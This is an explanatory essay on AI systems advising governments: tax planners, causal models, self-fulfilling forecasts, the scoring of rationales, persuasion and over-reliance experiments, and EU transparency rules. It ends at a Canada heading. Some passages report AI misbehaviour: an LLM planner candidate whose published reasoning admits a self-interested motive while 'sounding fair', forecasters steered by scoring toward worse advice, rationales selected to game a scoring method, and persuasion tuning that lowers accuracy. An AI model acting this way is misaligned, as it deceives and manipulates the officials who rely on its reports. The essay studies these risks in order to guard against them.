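In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) let an AI planner set income tax in a simulated economy. Four or ten workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses, while the planner chose a rate for each income bracket at the start of each tax year. Workers and planner both learned by trial and error. One of the planner's objectives was equality multiplied by productivity, so a 10% gain in either counted the same. With four workers, the planner's tax rates scored over 12% higher on this objective than those from a leading economic formula.

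In the four-worker economy, the planner set the highest average tax rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and the lowest on the brackets just below and just above. Zheng and colleagues wrote that the economies were too complex for an intuitive explanation of the schedules, though they could explain parts of the economy's behaviour. When the tax on one high bracket rose, the most skilled builder bought fewer materials, so the two least skilled workers earned less even though they never paid that rate. But a finance minister asked to justify the whole schedule could only reply that it had scored best in the simulation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on the simulation including every way people would respond. Real taxpayers could, for instance, emigrate.

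Several of the same researchers then built a system that was easier for people to read. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) simulated the Covid-19 pandemic in the United States, with AI systems choosing each state's restrictions and the federal government's payments to citizens. Each government's objective was *αH* + (1 − *α*)*E*, where *H* measures health, *E* measures the economy, and *α* is the weight on health. The researchers first set each *α* to the value that made that government's real policies score best. With these weights, the AI recommended federal payments of about $35 billion on average, compared with the actual $630 billion. When they quadrupled the federal government's priority on health relative to the economy, the recommended payments rose to $4.4 trillion. Someone shown only one of these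 recommendations could not tell how much it depended on the weight.

The restrictions followed a fairly simple formula with a visible weight for each input. They became stricter as infections rose and looser as more people recovered or got vaccinated. The formula also loosened them just because time had passed. Trott and colleagues pointed out that a policymaker might want to remove this time effect, which would have been hard to spot in a large neural network. The formula shows how the policy responds to events, but it does not prove that the responses are right.

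Later systems used language models, which can give reasons in words. In *LLM Economist* (2025), by Karten, Li and colleagues, a language model proposed tax rates for 100 simulated workers with invented biographies. On the simulation's own welfare index, its rates did 93% better than current US federal rates, while rates found by a systematic search of nearby schedules did 114% better. The prompt told the model which rates had scored best so far and asked it to try others, so much of the true explanation for a proposal is that similar rates had scored well.

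In another experiment, the workers elected the planner, and each candidate published its reasoning and its proposed tax rates before the vote. One candidate wrote that its platform "keeps my reinvestment margin high while sounding fair to the median voter". The workers could not have learned this motive from the rates alone. Published reasoning is useful when it reveals such a motive, but models can leave out what influenced them, so reasoning that mentions no selfish motive does not prove that there was none.

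*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to set tax rates that balance equality and productivity without calculating welfare explicitly. The paper presents this as an advantage because such calculations are contentious. TaxAgent scored best of the four tax systems simulated, but the model still trades some equality for some productivity whenever it changes a rate, and nobody can look up how much.

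### Whether governments should state their objectives

Officials may not want the weights written down either. In *“Explaining” machine learning reveals policy challenges* (*Science*, 2020), the economist Diane Coyle and the machine-learning researcher Adrian Weller argue that the demand to explain AI decisions raises political problems as well as technical ones. They point out that making objectives explicit may expose trade-offs that had been implicit.

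Coyle's *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* (Brookings, 2020) describes an algorithm that the British government used to set grades when the pandemic stopped school exams. The unstated aim was to prevent grade inflation, so the algorithm relied mainly on each school's past results. This penalised the best pupils at schools that had usually done badly. Small classes were exempt, which favoured private schools. After a few days of protest, the government dropped the algorithm's grades and used the teachers' predictions.

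But Coyle also defends vagueness, because it lets people who want different things agree on what to do. Politicians can settle the criteria for emergency business loans without deciding whether the aim is to save jobs or to get the money back. People who disagree about whether prison is for punishment or rehabilitation can still agree on sentencing guidelines. An algorithm needs a stated aim, and forcing people to choose one could break up a workable compromise.

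Some scholars reply that exposing the trade-off allows a better policy. Coyle cites a model of US bail decisions that would cut the prison population by 40% without increasing reoffending. If that meant refusing bail to more people from minorities, the government could require equal refusal rates across groups and, these scholars argue, still do better than judges. The exam case is also evidence against vagueness, since Coyle herself suggests that statisticians might have warned of the consequences if they had known the aim. Vagueness can protect officials as well as compromises. Gilbert describes policymakers who avoid measurable outcomes in case the results later reflect badly on them.

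Ministers can sometimes agree on a policy without revealing how much they value its benefits, if the explanation gives the break-even weight. At a 21% chance of a ban, the reserve is better than doing nothing for anyone who would pay more than $500 to spare a household from shortage. The explanation only needs to state that threshold, because a minister who would pay $600 and one who would pay $5,000 both favour the reserve. If one minister's value is below $500 and the other's is above it, they disagree about the decision itself, and vague language would only hide that.

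### Mulgan's proposal for shared causal models

Governments could also state their beliefs about cause and effect before they face a particular decision. *Knowledge Twins* (Mulgan, September 2026) proposes that every ministry and agency maintain a public account of what it thinks causes what, and with what effect. This "knowledge twin" would combine research, current data and the practical knowledge of people who do the work, relying heavily on governments' own language models to do so.

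Mulgan argues that every law or spending programme assumes some model of how the world works. In economic policy, governments publish many of their models and forecasts, and independent bodies such as Britain's Institute for Fiscal Studies examine the assumptions. He wants the same practice in other fields.

The grain ministry's twin might include its estimate that a reserve cuts the cost of a ban by $150 million, the cases behind that estimate, and the doubt about whether trade agreements prevent bans. An AI system would then have to use these figures or justify departing from them. A published estimate is also harder to adjust to suit a decision a minister has already made.

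The proposal has risks. Grain traders could use the ministry's estimates to work out how much it would pay in an emergency. Experts often disagree about causes, and a single official model could make a disputed estimate look settled. A twin would therefore need to show rival estimates and how the advice changes under each. It would also leave the weights to politicians, since a model of causes cannot determine how much sparing a household is worth.

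### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Publishing a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example in which no single forecast can be right. A government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. If the forecast is 80%, the government acts and there are few cases, but if it is 20%, the government does nothing and there are many.

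In other cases a forecast can make itself correct. Suppose the chance of a ban on grain exports is 10% if nobody publishes a forecast. Each 10 points in a published forecast raises that chance by 5 points, because worried importers buy early and drive up prices. Publishing 10% makes the true chance 15%. Publishing 20% makes it 20%, so that forecast is correct, but publishing it has doubled the chance of a ban.

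Boeken and colleagues propose forecasting the outcome separately for each action. In the Covid example, the system would predict many cases without distancing and few with it, and both predictions are right whatever the government does. The void clause in the ministry's first forecast is a cruder version, since it covers only the case in which the ministry does nothing. Separate forecasts for each action work if the forecast affects the outcome only through that action and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. If importers also react to the published number, the system has to forecast separately for publishing the number and for keeping it private.

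### Scoring advice that was followed

Forecasts for each action create a new problem, because the ministry can take only one of the actions. Suppose it has time to negotiate with only one of two countries for emergency grain. Talks with the first have a 50% chance of success, and talks with the second a 25% chance. The ministry will choose the country with the higher forecast.

An accurate system leads the ministry to choose the first country and gets an expected Brier score of 0.25. A system that wrongly gives the first country 20% and correctly gives the second 25% leads the ministry to choose the second. Its expected score is 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19, which is better because lower Brier scores are better, even though its advice is worse. The ministry never tests the false 20% because it didn't choose the first country. A developer could unintentionally produce this fault by training a system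 on the Brier scores of advice that was followed.

Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring the adviser partly on how well things turn out for the person advised. If a successful negotiation counts as 1, the accurate system has an expected score of 0.5 and the other system 0.25. This rewards the right choice but not accurate probabilities, since a forecast of 90% for the first country would lead to the same choice as 50%. So they add a bonus for accuracy, small enough that the adviser can't raise its expected score by steering the ministry to the more predictable country.

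Another solution removes the advantage of easy questions. The expected Brier score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), and only the first term measures the forecaster's error. With *n* similar decisions, an analyst can estimate that term as

(*r* − *q*)² − *r*(1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1)

where *q* is the forecast and *r* is the share of successes. If a system gave 30% for 20 negotiations and 8 succeeded, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.0126, or about −0.003. The true error cannot be negative, so these results give no sign that 30% was wrong.

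A government can also follow the advice in 90% of cases and take the other option in a randomly chosen 10%. It can then test forecasts about both options, giving each result from the rarer option nine times the weight of a result from the recommended one. This would suit food-safety inspections across hundreds of districts, and would also provide good causal evidence, but no minister would randomize decisions about a national grain reserve.

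For a single decision, the ministry can check only some of the parts. If it builds the reserve, it will learn whether the cost was $40 million and, if a ban comes, whether the damage was close to $50 million. It can't observe whether a ban would have cost $200 million without the reserve, and can only estimate this from similar countries that had no reserve. If no ban comes, the reserve will look like a waste of money, but the chance of a ban was only 29%, so this was the more likely result even if the advice was good.

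*Digital Twins Are Not Enough. We Need Decision Twins* (Srivastava and Bunge, 2026) makes the same point about a city that evacuates for a flood that never arrives. It proposes a "decision receipt", written when the decision is made, that records what the government decided, why, and who authorised it, with links to the evidence. If the city later finds a mistake in its drainage map, it should keep the faulty map alongside the correction. For the grain reserve, the receipt should include the forecast for each option, the estimated effects, the weights and the break-even probability, so that a later reviewer can judge the advice by what the ministry knew when it acted.

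## Whether readers can judge a forecast by its explanation

The minister who approves the grain reserve will probably read a page or two of reasons and decide whether a 29% chance of a ban sounds right, rather than rerun the system or recalculate the multipliers. Studies of human forecasters suggest that readers are not very good at judging a forecast by the reasons given for it. In most experiments with AI advice, reasons made people more willing to follow the advice but did little to help them notice when it was wrong.

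### Why people ask for reasons

Some forecasters argue that a probability loses most of its value without a rationale. Officials often glance at a calibration chart, accept that the forecaster has a good record, and then ask what to do with the number. The facts and models behind it may help them more. A ministry can use a count of past export bans again next year, and an expert who disputes one fact can change it and see how the forecast changes. Reasons also help a ministry combine forecasts, because they show whether the forecasters relied on separate evidence. Forecasting tournaments do little to produce such reasons. They score people on dozens of questions, so rough answers to all of them earn a higher score than a careful model of one.

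Others reply that rationales take time to write and that a number is often enough, as it is in weather forecasts. A series of bare forecasts shows when opinion shifts, and a gap between two forecasters' numbers shows where discussion would be worthwhile. The sceptics also suspect that officials sometimes ask for reasons because they do not trust the number. AI-written reasons may not solve this problem, because an official who thought the forecasters had invented the number may suspect the same of a language model's explanation.

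The two sides partly have different uses for a rationale in mind. Officials can use it as a source of facts, checking each one regardless of who or what supplied it. They can also use it to judge whether to believe the 29% forecast, but that works only if accurate forecasts tend to come with better rationales than inaccurate ones.

### Scoring human rationales

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, tested this on data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities and could add written reasons. The researchers kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463 rationales with a median length of 35 words.

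They then listed sixty reasoning patterns, mostly from research on judgement and forecasting, and predicted how each would relate to accuracy. The patterns fall into six families.

| Family | Patterns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and emotion | 11 | Relying on gut feeling; citing only evidence that supports one outcome |
| Analytical reasoning | 13 | Using a base rate; splitting the problem into parts |
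| Alignment and discipline | 10 | Giving a probability that matches the reasons; considering the time left |
| Evidential sourcing | 8 | Citing a news report; assessing whether a source is reliable |
| Integrative reasoning and cognitive framing | 13 | Relying on checkable facts; weighing points that conflict |
| Attitude and uncertainty management | 5 | Being open to contrary evidence; admitting to a guess |

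GPT-4o read each rationale along with the question and the forecast, and gave every pattern a 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). This cost about $400 for the whole collection. The researchers dropped ten patterns that hardly ever appeared and combined the other fifty into a composite score:

score = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₅₀*x*₅₀

Each *x* is the rating of one pattern, rescaled so that the patterns are comparable, and each *b* is that pattern's weight. The researchers chose the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that minimises the squared errors plus a penalty proportional to |*b*₁| + … + |*b*₅₀|. The penalty sets the weights of uninformative patterns to zero. They fitted the weights on four fifths of the questions, applied them to the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth, so that the score was never tested on the questions used to fit it.

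Some questions are easier than others, so the researchers compared each forecast with the median of the eleven before it. Suppose that median is 40%, a forecaster gives 20%, and the event does not happen. The median's Brier score is 0.16 and the forecaster's is 0.04, so the forecaster gets credit for the difference of 0.12. The researchers measured a person's accuracy over a season by averaging a similar comparison over all the questions the person had answered.

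The composite score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with a person's accuracy over a season. Older methods of text analysis, which rely on features such as word categories, had correlations of 0.06 and 0.39. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) had already used such methods in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* and found that top forecasters more often compare a question with similar past cases and weigh conflicting views.

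With a correlation of 0.19, a rationale's score is a weak guide to the accuracy of any one forecast. If scores and accuracy followed bell curves, the better-scoring of two rationales would belong to the more accurate forecast about 56% of the time. Between two people, with a correlation of 0.51, the one with the better score would be more accurate about 67% of the time. The difference is largely due to luck, which affects single outcomes much more than averages, so even a sound forecast of 10% will look bad the one time in ten that the event happens.

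When Karvetski and colleagues used one season to predict the next, a person's past accuracy was no better than the composite score at predicting the accuracy of single forecasts, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.16 respectively. Past accuracy was clearly better at predicting a person's accuracy over the whole season, with a correlation of 0.70 against 0.55. A ministry that has a good record of a forecaster's or system's past accuracy should therefore start with that record, and rely more on the rationale when the forecaster or system is new.

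### Signs of accuracy and signs of error

Accurate forecasts tended to come with explanations that relied on checkable facts, described the situation concretely, considered the time left, and matched the probability given. For example, on 20 December 2013 one forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-country talks with North Korea would resume before the new year, because little time remained and North Korea's leader had shown no willingness to discuss nuclear weapons.

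Forecasts tended to be less accurate when their rationales contained gut feeling, oversimplification, one-sided evidence, vague generalities or extreme confidence. They also tended to be less accurate when the words didn't match the number, for example when a forecaster called an export ban unlikely but gave it a 60% probability. The match between words and number had the largest weight in the composite score, and an official can check it in a minute. Forecasts with statistical reasoning tended to be more accurate, but only 19% of rationales contained it, while 77% contained some causal reasoning.

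Over 90% of the statistically significant correlations had the sign the researchers predicted. The weights of individual patterns are harder to interpret because the patterns overlap. For example, extreme confidence lowers a rationale's composite score, but calling an outcome inevitable or impossible raises it.

The study also cannot show that these patterns make forecasts more accurate. People who write careful rationales may also do more research, in which case adding a base rate to a finished rationale would not improve the forecast. Some evidence suggests a closer connection. The 2022 study reports that when the tournament's organisers trained randomly chosen participants in probability, their accuracy improved and their rationales included more statistics and facts.

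The score identified weak forecasts much better than it identified the best ones. The researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score. In the lowest group, Brier scores were on average 0.13 worse than the crowd's, and in the third-lowest they were 0.04 worse. From the seventh group to the ninth, accuracy improved by 0.02. A poor rationale is therefore a good reason to doubt a forecast, but an excellent one is only slightly better evidence of accuracy than an ordinary one.

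### How human readers compared

In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated the usefulness of some of the rationales on a five-point scale. Karvetski and colleagues compared the average ratings with the composite score on 5,190 rationales. They later repeated the comparison on 42,809 rationales from a separate study, whose questions resolved in summer 2025. The table gives correlations with accuracy.

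| Test | Single forecasts: score | Single forecasts: readers | Each person: score | Each person: readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, last season | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2025 questions | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The tournament's readers preferred long rationales. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 with length (measured as the square root of the word count), although length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of individual forecasts. They also overrated facts as a sign of accuracy and hardly penalised extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast. Readers often disagreed with each other, and the correlation between two readers' ratings of the same rationales averaged 0.33.

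The first comparison was not entirely fair to the readers, who did not see the probabilities and so could not check whether the words matched the number. GPT-4o could, and its training data may also have included the outcomes of questions that were about ten years old. The 2025 questions resolved after that data ended, and on those the readers were slightly better than the score at judging single forecasts. They still favoured longer rationales, with a correlation of 0.53. Readers can therefore pick up some real signs of accuracy, but a minister should be wary of being impressed by a rationale's length.

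### Rationales written by AI

Karvetski and colleagues scored only rationales written by people, in a tournament and an experiment, and their method may work much less well on AI-written ones. It mainly picked out hasty and one-sided reasoning, which a language model can easily avoid showing in its text. If the prompt asks for a base rate, reasons on both sides and the main uncertainties, nearly every rationale will include them, however poor the search for evidence behind it. A person who gives a base rate has probably looked for past cases, but a model can write "bans have followed about one poor harvest in four" without having counted any.

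The same problem may now affect human rationales. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which runs a forecasting platform, advises people to use tools such as ChatGPT or Claude to improve the logic of their rationales. If many do so, readers will learn less about a forecaster from the writing.

The closest evidence on AI comes from *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, in which a language model rated the reasoning of several forecasting models on five criteria: choice of sources, use of evidence, synthesis, recognition of uncertainty, and whether the prediction followed from the reasoning. GPT-5 did much better than the others on two of the five, and it also made better predictions. Human raters scored 170 of the predictions, and their scores differed from the language model's by less than half a point on average, out of a maximum of 4. This is good evidence that the ratings reflect something people can see in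 the text. But the grain ministry uses one system, and a comparison between models cannot show which of that system's forecasts to trust.

Training a system to score well would further weaken the link between a rationale's score and the forecast's accuracy. Suppose the grain system writes 12 rationales for the same 29% forecast and shows the ministry the highest-scoring one. On average, that rationale will score better than about 92% of those the system writes, but the forecast will be no more accurate. Scoring a rationale costs less than a cent, so a developer could do this for every forecast. The ministry should keep its scoring method out of the developer's training process and check from time to time whether high scores still go with accurate forecasts.

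### Convincing is not the same as correct

Researchers have already trained and prompted models to persuade people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss British political issues with 76,977 people. In some conversations, a second model chose from at least 12 possible replies the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. With open-source models, this increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points. Instructing models to provide facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate.

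*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems made about 12 claims per conversation and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

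Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, explaining 89% of the variation compared with 75%. The sample of groups is small, but the listeners' ratings are consistent with this result. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

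A forecasting report differs from these conversations. The researchers told the models to persuade, and the subjects were opinions on policy rather than the chance of an event. An official can also check a report's sources at leisure. The effects of the conversations mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that is too late to help a ministry that has to decide on a reserve within weeks. Like the tournament's readers, the people in these experiments responded to the quantity of information, so the 212 sources behind the forecast about colds could also impress an official.

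### Whether reasons make people accept bad advice

An explanation helps people judge advice only if it makes them more likely to accept good advice than bad. *Over-reliance* means following the AI when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting its advice when it is right.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment provided no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. The simplest interpretation is that explanations made people slightly more willing to follow the AI, whether or not it was right.

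An explanation that makes people more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong, can still improve decisions if the AI is usually right. Suppose it raises acceptance by 5 percentage points. If the AI is right 80% of the time, then for every hundred pieces of advice, people will accept four more that are right and one more that is wrong. If the AI is right only 40% of the time, they will accept two more that are right and three more that are wrong. An official who doesn't know how often the AI is right can't tell from the explanation whether it helps or harms.

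*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured the effect of an AI's explanation separately from that of its prediction. People first answered alone, then saw the prediction, and finally saw the explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not make them more accurate. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the prediction and 48.8% after seeing the explanation.

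The effect of an explanation can also depend on the reader's experience. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then switch. With a written explanation, people with no experience of AI switched to a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% of the time for those with experience. Experienced users switched to a wrong suggestion most often when the explanation was a bar chart (59.0%), so a ministry cannot assume that charts are safer than prose.

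Readers are also less critical of reasoning that leads to a conclusion they share. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people chains of reasoning with deliberate errors. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, and those who agreed were less likely to notice the errors. If a forecast predicts an export ban, an official who already expects one may therefore miss that its explanation counts the same harvest twice.

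Showing the model's own chain of thought does not solve this. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that reasoning traces and their summaries could make wrong answers harder to detect. The paper suggests that these texts resemble the steps an expert might take. The tests that removed and inserted articles showed that such a text may also omit what changed the forecast.

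Readers who see an AI's reasoning may also neglect what only they know, as *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found. In the grain case, an embassy official who has heard that the supplier's silos are fuller than reported might disregard this after reading a fluent account of the poor harvest. The researchers made one version of the reasoning by asking a model to turn its raw text into three supporting reasons, written as if it were still working out the answer. A commercial system could display similar text, and readers would be unable to tell that it was a later rewrite.

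It is also common for people to trust AI advice too little. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes experiments in which AI advice changed people's beliefs, but they still held on to their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate. An explanation that only made officials more suspicious would leave them worse off whenever the system was right.

### Whether AI help improves people's forecasts

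The main experiment on forecasting itself is now somewhat old. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, gave 991 people six forecasting questions. Some could consult an assistant instructed to follow superforecasters' methods, while others had one designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both groups were 24–28% more accurate than a control group, so the overconfident assistant, surprisingly, helped about as much as the other. Perhaps people ignored its probabilities and used its facts, or perhaps talking through a question improved their own thinking, but six questions are too few to tell.

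The first version of that paper appeared in 2024, when AI systems were worse at forecasting than the best people. Several systems now roughly match superforecasters on short-term questions, so many officials would do better to adopt a good system's forecast unchanged. A more useful experiment today would give officials a current system's forecasts, with and without rationales, and measure whether the officials' changes make the forecasts better or worse.

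Research on a different task suggests that readers might not be able to judge a forecast by its explanation. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared ways of checking whether social-science results can be reproduced. Teams with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI, but not better than human-only teams.

Heavy use of AI could also spread its errors to human forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found no evidence of this on Metaculus. But the study did not assign AI help at random, and the site's forecasters are experienced and care about calibration, so the result may not apply to a busy ministry. Little is known about how professional analysts use AI forecasts. In *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), Dreslin and Baweja wrote that it was still unclear how analysts use the uncertainty information AI systems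 give them, and they planned interviews to find out.

### Presentations that help readers notice errors

The most direct remedy is to include the case against the forecast. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* found that one-sided explanations consistently increased trust in wrong answers, while explanations that gave both the merits and the faults of an answer helped people decide when to trust it. The objections should be specific, since a general warning that the future is uncertain would be useless. For the grain forecast, one objection is that rising prices may only reflect the poor harvest and so add no new evidence. Without them, the forecast falls from 29% to 21%, below the 27% at which the reserve pays for itself.

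Officials can also write down their own estimate before they see the system's. This preserves what they know and shows how far the report moved them. If an official's final forecast is an average of the two, with weight *w* on the system's, then

final = (1 − *w*) × own first estimate + *w* × system's forecast

An official who starts at 15%, reads the system's forecast of 29%, and settles on 27% has moved 12 of the 14 points towards that forecast, giving it a weight of 0.86. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a forecasting experiment that asked for each person's own forecast first and then measured reliance this way. The ministry could also plant an error, such as a doubled harvest figure, in some of its practice reports. If officials give those reports as much weight as the sound ones, the explanations are not helping them find mistakes.

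There is limited evidence that making a first estimate reduces over-reliance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence in a person's first answer cut the odds of switching to a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. That protects people who are right but keeps confident people from correcting their mistakes. The inexperienced users who followed wrong suggestions 73.3% of the time had all made their own choice first. Everyone in these experiments gave a first answer, so the results don't show what would have happened without one.

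Choosing what to show may work better than showing everything. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), a language model's comments on each factor in a decision did not significantly improve people's performance, whether they saw the comments one by one or all together. The researchers then built a program to choose which comments to display by estimating how each would affect the person's decision. With the chosen comments, people made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong advice. But a program that can predict how a comment will change a minister's mind could also choose comments to persuade the minister to accept the recommendation, so the ministry would need to know what the program was designed to achieve.

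It may also help to present each piece of advice separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations improved people's use of advice by 3.8 percentage points when the AI gave a separate recommendation for each type of input, and by 2.1 points when it gave a single combined one. A grain report could give the forecast based on past bans alone, then the effect of the harvest, then the effect of the trade agreement, so that an official could accept one and reject another.

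Links to the evidence help only readers who open them. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gave people AI verdicts on factual claims, along with explanations and evidence. The more people trusted the AI, the more they followed its verdict (a correlation of 0.43) and the less they used the evidence (−0.29). One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Officials are therefore least likely to check the evidence when they trust a system, which is also when an error could do the most damage. The ministry can avoid this by having one official check the main sources behind every important forecast, even if nobody doubts it.

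## What transparency laws require of AI advice to governments

No law is likely to make the ministry carry out such a check. Under the main laws of the European Union, Canada, Britain and the United States, the ministry would not usually have to explain its 29% forecast to the public either, even though a ban could leave 100,000 households short of bread. A forecast for a whole country is not about any particular person, and rights to an explanation of AI mostly belong to people about whom an authority or a company has made a decision, such as a farmer whose subsidy application an algorithm has rejected.

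Two Australian cases show how little the public may learn. The New South Wales Productivity Commission predicted that technologies such as AI could raise the state's economic growth to 3.0% a year, using modelling "powered by Faethm AI". According to a November 2026 opinion article in The Point, *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy*, the commission's report mentions the tool many times but never properly explains it. In Tasmania, officials called a hotel developer's job forecast reasonable after using Microsoft's Copilot, although the state treasury had questioned the numbers.

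Some legal duties do apply to general policy, mainly through public registers, consultation and court review. The table lists the main rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | What | Does it cover a policy forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Whoever makes a fully automated decision | The person concerned | The logic and likely consequences | No |
| EU AI Act, right to explanation | The user of a high-risk system | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
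| EU AI Act, labelling | The publisher of AI-written text | Readers | That AI wrote it | Sometimes |
| Canada's directive | A federal department | An individual or business client | How and why it made the decision | No, but departments may comply voluntarily |
| Britain's recording standard | A government body | Anyone | What the tool does and how officials use it | Possibly |
| US rules on agency AI | A federal agency | The White House budget office, and partly the public | Uses, risks and tests | Possibly |
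| US court review | A federal agency | People who comment on a rule, and the courts | The assumptions and methods of a model | Yes, if a regulation relies on it |

### The European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. If an organisation makes a decision about a person by computer alone, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, that person can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this means, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. An account of how different data would have changed the result might be enough,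 but a mathematical formula would not.

The ruling therefore requires a faithful explanation and allows a counterfactual one. But it does not help anyone who wants to understand the grain forecast, because the forecast uses no personal data and an official, not a computer, decides on the reserve. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, but the amended rules would still concern decisions about individuals.

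The European Union's AI Act looks more promising, because its definition of an AI system includes systems that produce predictions and recommendations. *Article 86* gives a person the right to an explanation if an organisation has made a decision based on output from a listed high-risk system, the decision significantly affects that person, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. But a family that cannot find bread because the ministry built no reserve would struggle to show that it was the subject of a decision.

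The grain system is probably not high-risk anyway. INNOQ's *High-Risk AI Systems (Article 6(2))* summarises the eight areas on the high-risk list as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes systems that draft court judgments, as the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* confirms, but has no entry for systems that draft advice to a cabinet. Critical infrastructure covers the safety of water, gas, heating and electricity supplies, road traffic and digital networks, but not the supply of food. Article 86 also makes an exception for critical infrastructure, so the people affected by a failure there would not have this right to an explanation, even though the failure could harm a whole city at once.

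These limits are deliberate. The European Union warns in the Act's preamble against hampering innovative uses of AI in public administration that pose no high risk to people or organisations. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on uses that count as high-risk only when they concern natural persons (human beings, not companies). The Commission reviewed the list of high-risk uses in May 2026 and found no immediate need to change it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

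Even people whom Article 86 protects may have to wait to use it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Systems that public authorities already use by then have until 2 August 2030, unless they are significantly redesigned. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The amendment did not move the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out, and Article 86 formally took effect on that day. But the provisions that make a system high-risk do not yet apply to the listed uses, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on the right before December 2027.

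The Act's most useful requirement for a ministry is that suppliers of high-risk systems design them so that customers can interpret the output, and provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and any features that help to explain its results. The grain ministry would want the same information, but it has to ask for it in its contract because its system is not on the list.

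Some duties apply whatever the risk, and Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that they took effect in August 2026. Suppliers must mark AI-generated text in a way that software can detect, though those whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that the rules also cover AI text on matters of public interest. If the ministry published the system's report on grain, it would have to disclose that AI had written it, unless an official had reviewed the text and the ministry took editorial responsibility. In either case, readers would have no right to the reasons for the 29%.

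The July amendment also gave the EU's AI Office the power to order companies under its supervision to explain their AI systems. A company that gives incomplete answers during an inspection can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The office does not need a complaint from an affected individual to use this power. However, the explanation goes to the regulator for use in enforcing the Act, and a citizen would not learn from it why the government had bought grain.

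### Canada

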